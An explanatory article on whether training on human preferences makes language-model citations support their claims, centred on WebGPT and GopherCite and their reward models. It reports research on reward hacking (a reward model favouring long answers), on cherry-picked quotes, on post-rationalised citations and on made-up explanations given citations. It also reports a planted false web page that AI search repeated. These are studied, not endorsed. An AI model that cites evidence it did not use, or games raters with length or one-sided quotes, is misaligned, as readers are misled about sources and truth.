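# Does training on human preferences for cited answers make the citations support the claims?

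## Cited answers, preference training and what counts as support

A cited answer is a reply to a question with links to sources that should support its statements. Language models now routinely write such answers by searching the web, reading some of the pages they find and composing a few sentences or paragraphs with numbered citations. Products that work this way are called search assistants or, in some papers, generative search engines.

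Some of these models learned to cite sources partly from human preferences. People compared two cited answers to the same question and picked the better one, and training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those they had picked. In an early example, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to browse the web and answer with references. Whether such training makes citations support the claims is a separate question. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that many citations in four commercial products did not support the sentence beside them.

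### From a question to a cited answer

Google's developer documentation describes how its Gemini models produce answers with citations from web searches. The model first determines whether a web search could improve its answer to the user's question. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, then processes the results and combines them into a reply with inline citations.

Each marker has a small record attached to it. In Google's format, the record links a stretch of the answer, identified by its first and last character, to one or more web sources. OpenAI's search tool returns a similar record, with the address and title of the cited page and the position in the text where the citation applies. Developers can also supply their own documents for a model to cite, and OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* explains how to prepare the material and instruct the model to write the markers.

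This shows which page is cited for each sentence, but not whether the page contains what the sentence asserts. A link to an irrelevant page has the same format as a link to one that supports the claim, so a reader has to open the page to tell which it is.

### How preference training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps in preference training. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the first model further.

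The reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The usual way of connecting such numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength *p*, and answer A beats answer B with probability *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). Writing each strength as *e* to the power *r* and dividing through gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

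The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. A single score has no meaning by itself because the predictions depend only on the gap, so adding five points to every score would leave them unchanged.

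Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected) over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. In the second case, training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. Over thousands of pairs, the gaps between scores come to reflect how reliably people prefer one kind of answer to another.

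Developers commonly use the finished reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n, the system draws several answers to the same question, say 64, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but takes extra computation for every question. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on average. They normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimizing hard enough for the score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

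Lambert lists preference training as a stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which the reward comes from checking the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. He describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. That is some reason for caution about citations, since whether a page supports a sentence has little to do with style.

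### When a source supports a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed the test that much later work relies on, called "attributable to identified sources". A source passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

Their main example concerns George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks about his first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone because it names neither the man nor the date, so the reader first spells out what it means in context, which is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. It doesn't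 mention his age, but the reader can calculate it from those dates, so the statement counts as supported.

Support therefore allows for some inference, and readers will not always agree on how much. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader still has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and that the times are all for the same edition. Trained annotators in their studies reached moderate to high agreement, which is good enough for comparing systems, but a measured rate of support still depends somewhat on who the annotators were.

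### Citation recall and citation precision

An answer usually contains several statements and citations, so an auditor needs a way to combine the individual judgements. Liu and colleagues use two measures, both of which treat each sentence as one statement.

Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support

Citation precision = (*T*_full + *T*_partial) ÷ *N*

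For recall, every statement about the outside world needs support, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Exceptions include a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. For precision, *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *T*_full is the number that support their whole sentence.

*T*_partial counts citations that support only part of their sentence, provided that the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol. One cited page supports the claim about cardiovascular health and the other supports the claim about cholesterol, so both citations count in full. Without this rule, a system would lose marks for combining sources that each support part of a sentence.

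The harmonic mean of the two measures, F1, is high only when both of them are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A three-sentence answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, which Liu and colleagues use as their opening example, shows how the counting goes.

| Sentence, in brief | Its citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The telescope's purpose is to look into dusty clouds where stars and planets form | None | No |
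| Webb took the first direct picture ever of an exoplanet, and also photographed the Pillars of Creation | Citation 1: no support. Citation 2: partial support | No |
| The telescope will study the next interstellar object to pass by | Citation 3: full support | Yes |

One of the three sentences is fully supported, so recall is 1/3. Citation 3 counts toward precision. Citation 1 does not, because it links to a NASA page about Webb confirming that an exoplanet exists, not taking the first picture of one. Citation 2 supports the claim about the Pillars of Creation, but no citation supports the exoplanet claim, so the sentence is not fully supported and citation 2 gets no partial credit. Precision is therefore (1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, and F1 is also 1/3.

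Deleting citations 1 and 2 without changing the text would leave recall at 1/3 but raise precision to 100% and F1 to 50%, although the answer would be no better supported. Recall has the opposite weakness, because a system could raise it by citing every page on the internet after every sentence. Cutting the exoplanet claim instead would be an honest repair. Citation 2 would then support its whole sentence, and both precision and recall would rise to 2/3.

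The second sentence also shows the drawback of working with whole sentences, since it combines a good claim with a bad one. Many audits therefore use a smaller unit, the claim-citation pair, which is one claim and one source cited for it.

### Truth, faithful use and perceived utility

A claim can be false even when its citation supports it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to back its answers with exact quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) quotes BBC journalist Thomas Germain's account of publishing a deliberately false web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within a day,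 Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. A citation to his page would pass Rashkin and colleagues' attribution test, which intentionally leaves out truth. They treat the quality of the source as something to measure separately.

A citation can also support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that is given two documents and asked to name the capital of Germany. The first document states that the capital is Berlin, and the second that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the second document, the answer is true but the citation doesn't support it. If it cites the first, the citation supports the answer, but the model may have already known the answer and looked for a matching document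 afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is the same whether or not the model did this. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal influence on it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this behaviour in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, their baseline model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the question again, the model cited the episode instead, although the Ledger article was still there. On three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the model's citations moved in this way. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct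 answers did about as badly, in an experiment large enough to detect a difference of roughly seven percentage points. The test shows that surface wording can change which passage a model cites. It does not directly show which passage the model originally relied on, so these rates suggest that some citations may be unfaithful but do not measure how many are.

A reader who only wants to check a claim needs a page that supports it, whether or not the model used that page to reach its answer. A reader who takes the citations as an account of why the model gave its answer also needs the model to have based that answer on the cited sources. Menick and colleagues wrote that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" this.

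Perceived utility is a separate measure. Liu and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that a response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". An answer can have sound citations and still score badly. Given an essay question on whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Microsoft's Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so the citations supported the text but the answer was of little use. An answer that seems useful but lacks support is more worrying. The James Webb answer reads well, and people who ask about the telescope probably know little about it, so they will struggle to spot the unsupported sentences.

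### What a preference label can teach about citations

A preference label covers a whole answer. The rater may have considered clarity, length, relevance and sources, but the reward model receives only one overall comparison of the two answers. Nakano and colleagues let their raters record more detailed judgements but trained only on the overall comparison.

Training on human preferences will improve support only if raters check for it. A rater who does not open the cited pages can still prefer an answer because it has many citations or cites a respectable-sounding title, and these are much easier to produce than support. Even when raters do check, the reward model has to learn to judge support from their preferences. If its input includes the answer and a link but not the text of the page, it cannot compare the claim with the source, and can at best learn what well-sourced answers tend to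 look like.

Even a reward model that has learned to reward support may give it too little weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that raters choose a supported answer over an otherwise identical unsupported one 55% of the time, and a fuller, more confident answer over a plainer one 73% of the time. Under the formula, support adds 0.2 points of reward and fullness adds 1. If the two simply add up, a full answer without support scores 0.8 points more than a plain answer with it. Best-of-n would pick the unsupported answer when choosing between the two, and reinforcement learning would make such answers more common. The penalty for drifting from the starting model would slow this down without favouring support over fullness. The effect of preference training on support therefore depends on how much raters' choices reward it compared with other qualities that they like and that a model can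 supply more easily.

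## WebGPT: preferences over answers with collected quotes

OpenAI designed WebGPT so that raters could check the sources behind the answers they compared. Raters read the quoted passages along with each answer, and their instructions put unsupported claims first among the criteria. This makes WebGPT a favourable test of whether a model can learn from preferences to cite sources that support its claims.

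Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations.

### Browsing, quoting and answering

The model works in a text-only web browser. At each step it receives a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of its past actions, and it replies with one command. It then gets a fresh summary and has no other memory of earlier steps.

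| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
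| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without answering |

Any other text is an invalid action, which uses up a turn but has no other effect. In the main evaluations, the model had at most 100 turns. The browser hides links to Reddit and Quora so the model can't copy existing answers from those sites.

*WebGLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes a rival system and counts the commands in 272 WebGPT sessions that OpenAI published. On average, the largest WebGPT model ran 3.8 searches, opened 7 links and saved 3.5 quotes per question.

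The quote command matters most for citations. It saves an extract only if the text appears on the current page, ignoring capitals and spacing, and stores the page's title and domain with it. WebGPT therefore cannot cite a page that does not exist or put invented words into a quotation it has saved. Once browsing ends, the model receives only the question and its numbered quotes, and writes an answer with the numbers in brackets after its claims. The software does not check that a claim follows from the quote or that the number is the right one, so both depend on what the model has learned.

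One published answer, to a randomly chosen question, explains why people consider certain words "bad". The model collected five quotes from three websites and cited two, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. The answer's sentence about people swearing when they feel strong emotions follows the quote almost word for word. Its opening sentence, that we have all been taught not to use certain words in public, has no citation. That sentence would count as unsupported under the recall measure that Liu, Zhang and Liang used for commercial products, but WebGPT's raters could accept it as common knowledge.

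### Four methods of training

A model trained only to predict text hasn't learned to use the browser's commands, so OpenAI paid contractors to answer questions in a graphical version of the same browser and collected about 6,000 demonstrations. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree, and the five most active provided about half of the data.

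Nakano and colleagues used the data in four ways:

- **Imitation.** They fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the commands that the human demonstrators had issued, from the first search to the final answer. They call this behaviour cloning.
- **Reward modelling.** They built the reward model from a copy of the imitation model, using about 16,000 comparisons and keeping the rest for evaluation.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the imitation model further against the reward model.
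- **Best-of-n.** They had a model make 4, 16 or 64 attempts at each question.

The reward model's input included the question, the answer and the text of the quotes, so it could, in principle, learn to compare a claim with the quote cited for it. Because the input did not include the rest of the page, the model could not detect whether the next paragraph contradicted the quote.

In best-of-n, each attempt can include its own browsing, so the reward model chooses between different sets of sources as well as different write-ups. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is one reason best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. With the 175-billion-parameter model, raters preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only version 68% of the time, and preferred answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

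OpenAI's best model therefore combined imitation with best-of-64, without reinforcement learning. For this model, OpenAI used human preferences only to choose which of 64 answers to show the reader, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Why OpenAI required references

OpenAI says it made WebGPT cite sources because raters can check whether a quoted passage supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. Judging whether an explanation of interest rates is true, for example, may require an economist's training. OpenAI adds that citations make the rating task less ambiguous, so raters disagree less.

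Raters did no research of their own. They judged a claim "supported" if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Unlike the definition of support in most later audits, this one lets obvious claims pass without a citation and makes the reliability of the source part of the judgement.

### What raters judged and what training kept

In the full procedure, a rater read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and then marked how well each claim in the answer was supported and how relevant it was to the question. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several points, including coherence and the amount of unsupported information. Finally, the rater compared their overall usefulness on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

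For the overall comparison, OpenAI told raters to use their own judgement but to consider these points roughly in order:

1. Whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. Whether it answers the core question
3. Whether it gives additional helpful information
4. How coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. How much irrelevant information it contains

Unsupported information is the first point, and citation errors are only part of the fourth. A true statement with the wrong citation number would therefore count against an answer much less than a statement that none of the quotes supported.

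For most of the project, raters had to complete the whole procedure on 10% of tasks and only the final comparison on the other 90%. Towards the end, OpenAI also made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory.

Training used only the final comparison, and Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better". The reward model was therefore trained on which answer people preferred, but not on how strongly they preferred it or why.

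OpenAI tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations as an additional task, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. That accuracy measured how well the model predicted raters' overall choices, not how well it recognised unsupported claims. The extra task could have made it better at recognising unsupported claims without helping much with overall choices, especially if support decided only a minority of comparisons. The 19,578 comparisons that OpenAI released contain the questions, quotes, answers and overall scores, but not the claim-by-claim marks, so outsiders cannot use them to repeat the experiment.

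Two raters agreed on the overall comparison about 73% of the time, counting a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. Raters and OpenAI's researchers agreed 74% of the time. Chance would give about 50%. If all pairs of answers were equally hard to compare and there were no ties, 73% would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The signal is usable but noisy, and these figures don't measure how well raters agreed about whether the citations supported the claims.

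In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), outside researchers Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the released comparisons, starting from Llama, a 7-billion-parameter open model. It gave the higher score to the answer raters preferred in 61.5% of pairs. Its scores correlated strongly with answer length (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation), even though raters had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the score, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

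OpenAI's reward model may not have done the same, since it was up to 25 times larger and its input included the quotes. Singhal and colleagues' examples contain only questions and answers, which suggests that their reward model was not given the quotes. The comparisons also contain some signal besides length, because another way of training the reward model kept its accuracy at 62.5% and halved the correlation with length. Still, their experiment is an example of the danger described in the previous section. Raters had instructions to put support first, but a model trained on their choices mostly learned to give long answers higher scores.

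### What the preference results measure

OpenAI's best model did well in all the main comparisons on ELI5 questions.

| Comparison | Preference for the best model | What raters compared |
|---|---|---|
| Against human demonstrators | 56% | Answers with references, under the detailed instructions |
| Against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% | Answers without citations, under minimal instructions |
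| Against the imitation-only model | 68% | Overall quality |

None of these figures measures how well the citations support the claims. The Reddit comparison cannot, because Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters who did not know the detailed criteria. They did this to keep the comparison fair, since Reddit answers rarely cite anything. In the other two, support was one of several things that could decide the overall choice, so an answer could win by being more complete when both were equally well supported.

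The closest measure of support is a separate comparison of factual accuracy, in which WebGPT did about as well as the demonstrators. Raters did no outside research, so they must have judged accuracy largely from the quotes. WebGPT's overall advantage over the demonstrators therefore seems to have come mostly from something other than better support. Because this comparison was with humans, it doesn't show whether best-of-64 was more accurate than the imitation-only model. Nakano and colleagues did not publish the share of claims that raters marked as supported, whereas DeepMind reported support as a separate rating for GopherCite the following year.

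The WebGPT researchers did not directly test whether the model hallucinated less than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions. They believed that it did, but found that raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. The errors the researchers saw were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. The raters' difficulty is worrying because the method relies on them to notice such errors.

The WebGPT paper tested truth on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. Some of the failures came from quoting unreliable pages, which can support a false answer. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

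### The incentive to cherry-pick

Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. Raters see only the quotes the model saved. If nine pages contradict a claim and one supports it, an answer that quotes only the supporting page will look better supported than an answer that reports the disagreement.

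The WebGPT paper describes the model's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question as an early sign of cherry-picking. A small experiment tested this tendency with sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. For example, one set asked whether the moon landing could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. The affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often. However, there were only 60 questions, and the models still rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. The experiment also didn't examine how the models chose their quotes, so it is weak evidence that they cherry-pick them.

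OpenAI expected one-sided quoting to get worse as models improved, and proposed training models to look for evidence on both sides of a claim. It also warned that citations give answers an "air of authority" that can hide basic mistakes. Checking whether citations support the claims would not detect either problem. For example, an answer built from one-sided quotes can still have a supporting citation for every claim.

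### An independent check of support

The best direct evidence on whether WebGPT's quotes support its answers comes from outside OpenAI. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) took 100 ELI5 questions and the WebGPT answers that OpenAI had published. They gave WebGPT's quotes to GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Llama family, and had both answer the same questions.

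Three annotators then judged whether the documents fully supported, partly supported or did not support each sentence, and the majority's choice became the final label. Agreement was fairly high, at 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For answers written without any documents, the annotators checked each sentence against WebGPT's quotes.

| Model | Documents it received | Sentences | Supported | Partly | Not supported |
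|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Its own quotes | 649 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT's quotes | 659 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca | WebGPT's quotes | 545 | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Human demonstrators' quotes | 661 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 896 | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca | None | 447 | 23% | 6% | 71% |

WebGPT's 95% is a high rate, and its lead over GPT-3.5 is too large to attribute to chance with about 650 sentences on each side. In the bottom two rows, more than a fifth of the sentences had support in documents that the model had never seen, so support does not show that a model used a document faithfully.

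The cause of WebGPT's lead is much less clear. Chen and colleagues credit fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, which WebGPT had and the other two lacked. But WebGPT was trained on both imitation and preferences, and the study has no imitation-only version. Imitation could account for much of the lead, since OpenAI had told its demonstrators to support their answers with trustworthy references. OpenAI compared an imitation-only model with the best-of-64 model on overall preference. Scoring those two models for support would have separated the effect of preferences from that of imitation.

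Imitation of the human demonstrators may not fully explain how well WebGPT's quotes support its answers. Chen and colleagues also ran an automatic checker over all 271 questions in the set. It rated 91% of WebGPT's sentences as supported by WebGPT's quotes, but only 76% of the demonstrators' sentences as supported by their own. A model that only imitated the demonstrators might be expected to do about as well as they did. I would not give this comparison much weight, though.

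The checker's scores were lower than human annotators' scores by varying amounts. For GPT-3.5, the checker's score was 74% and the annotators' was 85%. The checker may also work better on near-copies of a source than on free paraphrases. The demonstrators, who often quoted sparingly, could leave common knowledge uncited.

The comparison between models has other weaknesses. WebGPT has 25 times as many parameters as Alpaca, so Alpaca's 61% may partly reflect its size. The documents given to GPT-3.5 and Alpaca were passages that WebGPT had picked for its own answer, and the reward model had then picked that combination of passages and answer from 64 attempts. The prompt for these two models asked for a long answer "using information from the documents", but didn't tell them to use only that information or to cite anything.

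The quality of the documents mattered too. Chen and colleagues sampled 20 questions and judged WebGPT's quotes sufficient to answer 85% of them, compared with 50% for the demonstrators' quotes. GPT-3.5's support was 12 percentage points lower with the demonstrators' quotes than with WebGPT's. WebGPT may therefore have succeeded partly because it found good passages, which make a supported answer easier to write.

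Finally, the annotators judged each sentence against the full set of quotes, not just the quotes cited beside it. A sentence with a wrong or missing citation could therefore still count as supported. If a sentence's own cited quotes support it, the full set does too, so 95% is an upper limit on citation recall for these answers when support is judged from the quotes alone.

The unsupported sentences only partly fit OpenAI's description of WebGPT's errors as mostly faulty paraphrasing and combining. Chen and colleagues classed 10 of the only 17 unsupported sentences as invented content and 7 as incorrect combinations of material from the documents. Incorrect combinations still made up a larger share of errors than they did for GPT-3.5, which produced 3 incorrect combinations and 22 inventions with the same quotes. In one incorrect combination, from a model the study does not name, the source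 said that explosions produce larger P waves (the fastest seismic waves) relative to S waves than earthquakes do. The answer attributed the larger P waves to natural earthquakes. Most of the sentence was copied from the source, which makes a mistake like this easy for a rater to miss.

### Whether the inline citations were right

Liu, Lai and colleagues did check the inline citations. They had 15 people with master's-level education rate answers to the 272 published questions. On their scale for citation accuracy, 3 means all the citations are correct and 2 means a few are missing or wrong. The largest WebGPT model averaged 2.84, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 2.77, and an early version of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, scored 2.51.

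The smaller and larger WebGPT models had almost equally accurate citations, but the smaller model scored only 2.10 out of 3 for correctness, against 2.89 for the larger one. This shows that a model can cite sources well and still give much less correct answers. The similar citation accuracy also suggests that size alone does not explain WebGPT's results.

Liu, Lai and colleagues also gave WebGPT's references to GPT-3, with a prompt showing how to write a cited answer. GPT-3 scored 2.73 for citation accuracy, not far below WebGPT's 2.84. Raters judged that 97% of GPT-3's answers relied only on the references, compared with 99% of WebGPT's. A good prompt therefore seems to have achieved most of what WebGPT's training on thousands of demonstrations and comparisons did, at least once WebGPT had found the sources.

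These raters were probably more lenient than Chen and colleagues' annotators, who found about 30 sentences without full support in 100 WebGPT answers. If only 1% of answers went beyond their references, the annotators should have found far fewer. Some of the sentences combined the sources incorrectly, which might not count as using outside knowledge, but that does not explain the whole difference. The raters' leniency may partly explain the small gap between WebGPT and GPT-3.

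Liu, Lai and colleagues also measured how a preference step alone affected how well citations supported claims, which neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues did. They trained a reward model on upvotes from online question-and-answer forums and used it to choose among their own system's answers. Citation accuracy barely changed, from 2.72 to 2.76, while the share of answers that relied only on the references fell from 96% to 94%. Ratings for correctness and truthfulness rose. Forum users were not judging citations, so this result is weak evidence of what WebGPT's more careful comparisons could do.

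One example question in the WebGPT paper is why soap washes almost anything off your hands except its own scent. None of the three references mentions scent. Without the reward model, the system made up an explanation and put a citation after it. The answer that the reward model chose also contained a made-up explanation, but with no citation.

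## GopherCite: support as a rating of its own

In 2022, DeepMind asked raters which answer they preferred and, separately, whether a quote supported an answer. It used both judgements to train a model called GopherCite, whereas WebGPT had learned only from raters' overall choices. GopherCite and its successor, Sparrow, were research systems and are no longer current. The GopherCite experiment still matters because it compared versions of one model with and without preference training and measured how often each version's quotes supported its answers.

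### Claim, title and quote

GopherCite started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Software, rather than the model, sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, fetches up to ten pages and gives the model long extracts from them. The model then writes a single string containing a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page, each in its own kind of bracket. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence listing the characters, including a talking Great Dane.

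The model writes from left to right, so the claim comes before the quote:

P(claim, quote | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quote | claim, question, pages)

The last term means that the model picks a quote to fit a claim it has already written. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, host Daniel Filan worried that this trains a model to "confabulate convincing-sounding evidence". Irving, a co-author of the GopherCite paper, replied that the model has the page in front of it when it writes the claim, so researchers at least know which document it had. Finding out whether the quote was the real reason for the answer would take interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. His team had not done that for GopherCite, so the paper does not claim that the model uses its quotes faithfully.

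DeepMind kept quotes exact with constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose from. GopherCite can use any token while writing a claim. In the title, it can use only tokens that continue the title of one of the supplied pages, and in the quote, only tokens that match the text of those pages. Menick and colleagues found that even without these limits, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after only 60 steps of supervised fine-tuning.

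An exact quote can still be the wrong one. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) put a similar constraint on two small open models. On questions from 32 fields of expertise, one model scored 66 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 27 for quoting the right passages. The true gap may be smaller, because the passage score measures overlap with a reference passage and would mark down a good quote from elsewhere on the page. The constraint ensures only that the quoted words come from the source, so GopherCite's raters had to judge whether they supported the claim.

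### Two ratings and a preference

Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quote and page title but no link, and had instructions not to look anything up. They judged each answer on two points:

- **Plausible:** the answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
- **Supported:** the quote is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

An answer did not count as supported if the rater knew it was false. This differs from Rashkin and colleagues' test, which does not consider whether a statement is true.

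The raters then chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer was both supported and plausible, they were instructed to choose it. Otherwise, they could decide based on helpfulness, brevity and fluent English. Preferences in GopherCite therefore depended largely on support, far more than in WebGPT, where support was the first of several considerations that raters weighed for themselves.

DeepMind also screened its raters, keeping only those who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time on a set of test comparisons. In the first round, 24 out of 100 passed.

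DeepMind used the ratings at two stages of training. It showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers and asked raters to pick out the good ones, rather than paying people to write answers for training. The supervised model learned from about 5,000 answers that raters had marked as both supported and plausible.

DeepMind then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 pairs of answers. Human raters had not compared 5,817 of these pairs, which DeepMind built automatically from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia. Some of the automatic pairs contained the same answer twice, once with its real evidence and once with random sentences, with the version with real evidence labelled as better. When the researchers checked 50 of the automatic pairs, they agreed with 87% of the labels.

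The training loss had two halves:

Loss = ½ × (preference loss + supported-and-plausible loss)

Half of the reward model's training loss is the preference loss described earlier, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The other half penalises the model for wrongly predicting whether raters marked an answer as both supported and plausible. Because this is a single yes-or-no prediction, the model never had to predict support alone.

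Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the question, the claim and the chosen quote, but not the page, so that it would have the same information as the raters. As with WebGPT, neither the reward model nor the raters had access to contrary evidence elsewhere on the page.

### How far support rose

DeepMind tested the models on two small sets of questions. Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google, most of which have short factual answers. The ELI5 questions call for explanations, and DeepMind kept only those whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which probably made them easier to answer with a source.

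The table gives the share of answers that most raters judged both supported and plausible, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8% ± 6.7 (n = 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (n = 16) |
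| Reference answer with reference evidence | 83.5% ± 5.7 | – |

Menick and colleagues call the improvement from human preferences decisive, which is too strong for reinforcement learning alone. It raised the number of good answers by 12 on each set, from 58 to 70 on Natural Questions and from 44 to 56 on ELI5. If we allow for chance in both scores and treat them as independent, the gain is 10.4 ± 10.7 points on Natural Questions and 9.9 ± 10.4 on ELI5, so each interval just includes zero. Pooling the two sets gives 10.2 ± 7.5 points, which excludes zero. A real gain is therefore likely, but it could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 points.

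The gains from reranking are much more certain. Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from the supervised model added 29.6 ± 9.8 points on Natural Questions and 21.5 ± 10.3 on ELI5. Some of this gain probably came from finding a better page, since each answer drew on only one search result.

The top scores are probably slightly too high, because DeepMind chose whether to use 16 or 64 attempts based on results from the same test questions. When it later rated GopherCite's best-of-16 answers again on the 121 ELI5 questions, 59% passed, down from 66.9%. Chance could also explain that difference, but either way the 66.9% figure is imprecise.

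Most of the improvement on Natural Questions must have been in support, because around 90% of the answers were plausible anyway. The ELI5 results are less clear-cut, because the share of plausible answers fell as the reward model chose among more attempts by the model trained with reinforcement learning. An answer can also have support and still be useless. In one example from the paper, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with the same words.

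The raters on Natural Questions came from the pool that supplied the training data, so the model could have learned their particular habits. For ELI5, DeepMind recruited new raters, and the gain from reinforcement learning was about the same size. The model is therefore less likely to have merely learned to please one group.

This is the clearest early evidence that preference training can raise support. The supervised model had already learned from answers that people judged to be supported, and using the reward model still improved support further. But DeepMind trained the reward model on human preferences, explicit support ratings and the automatic FEVER pairs, and did not test them separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much the preferences alone contributed, or whether ordinary preferences, from raters without a rule that puts support first, would have the same effect.

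### Declining to answer

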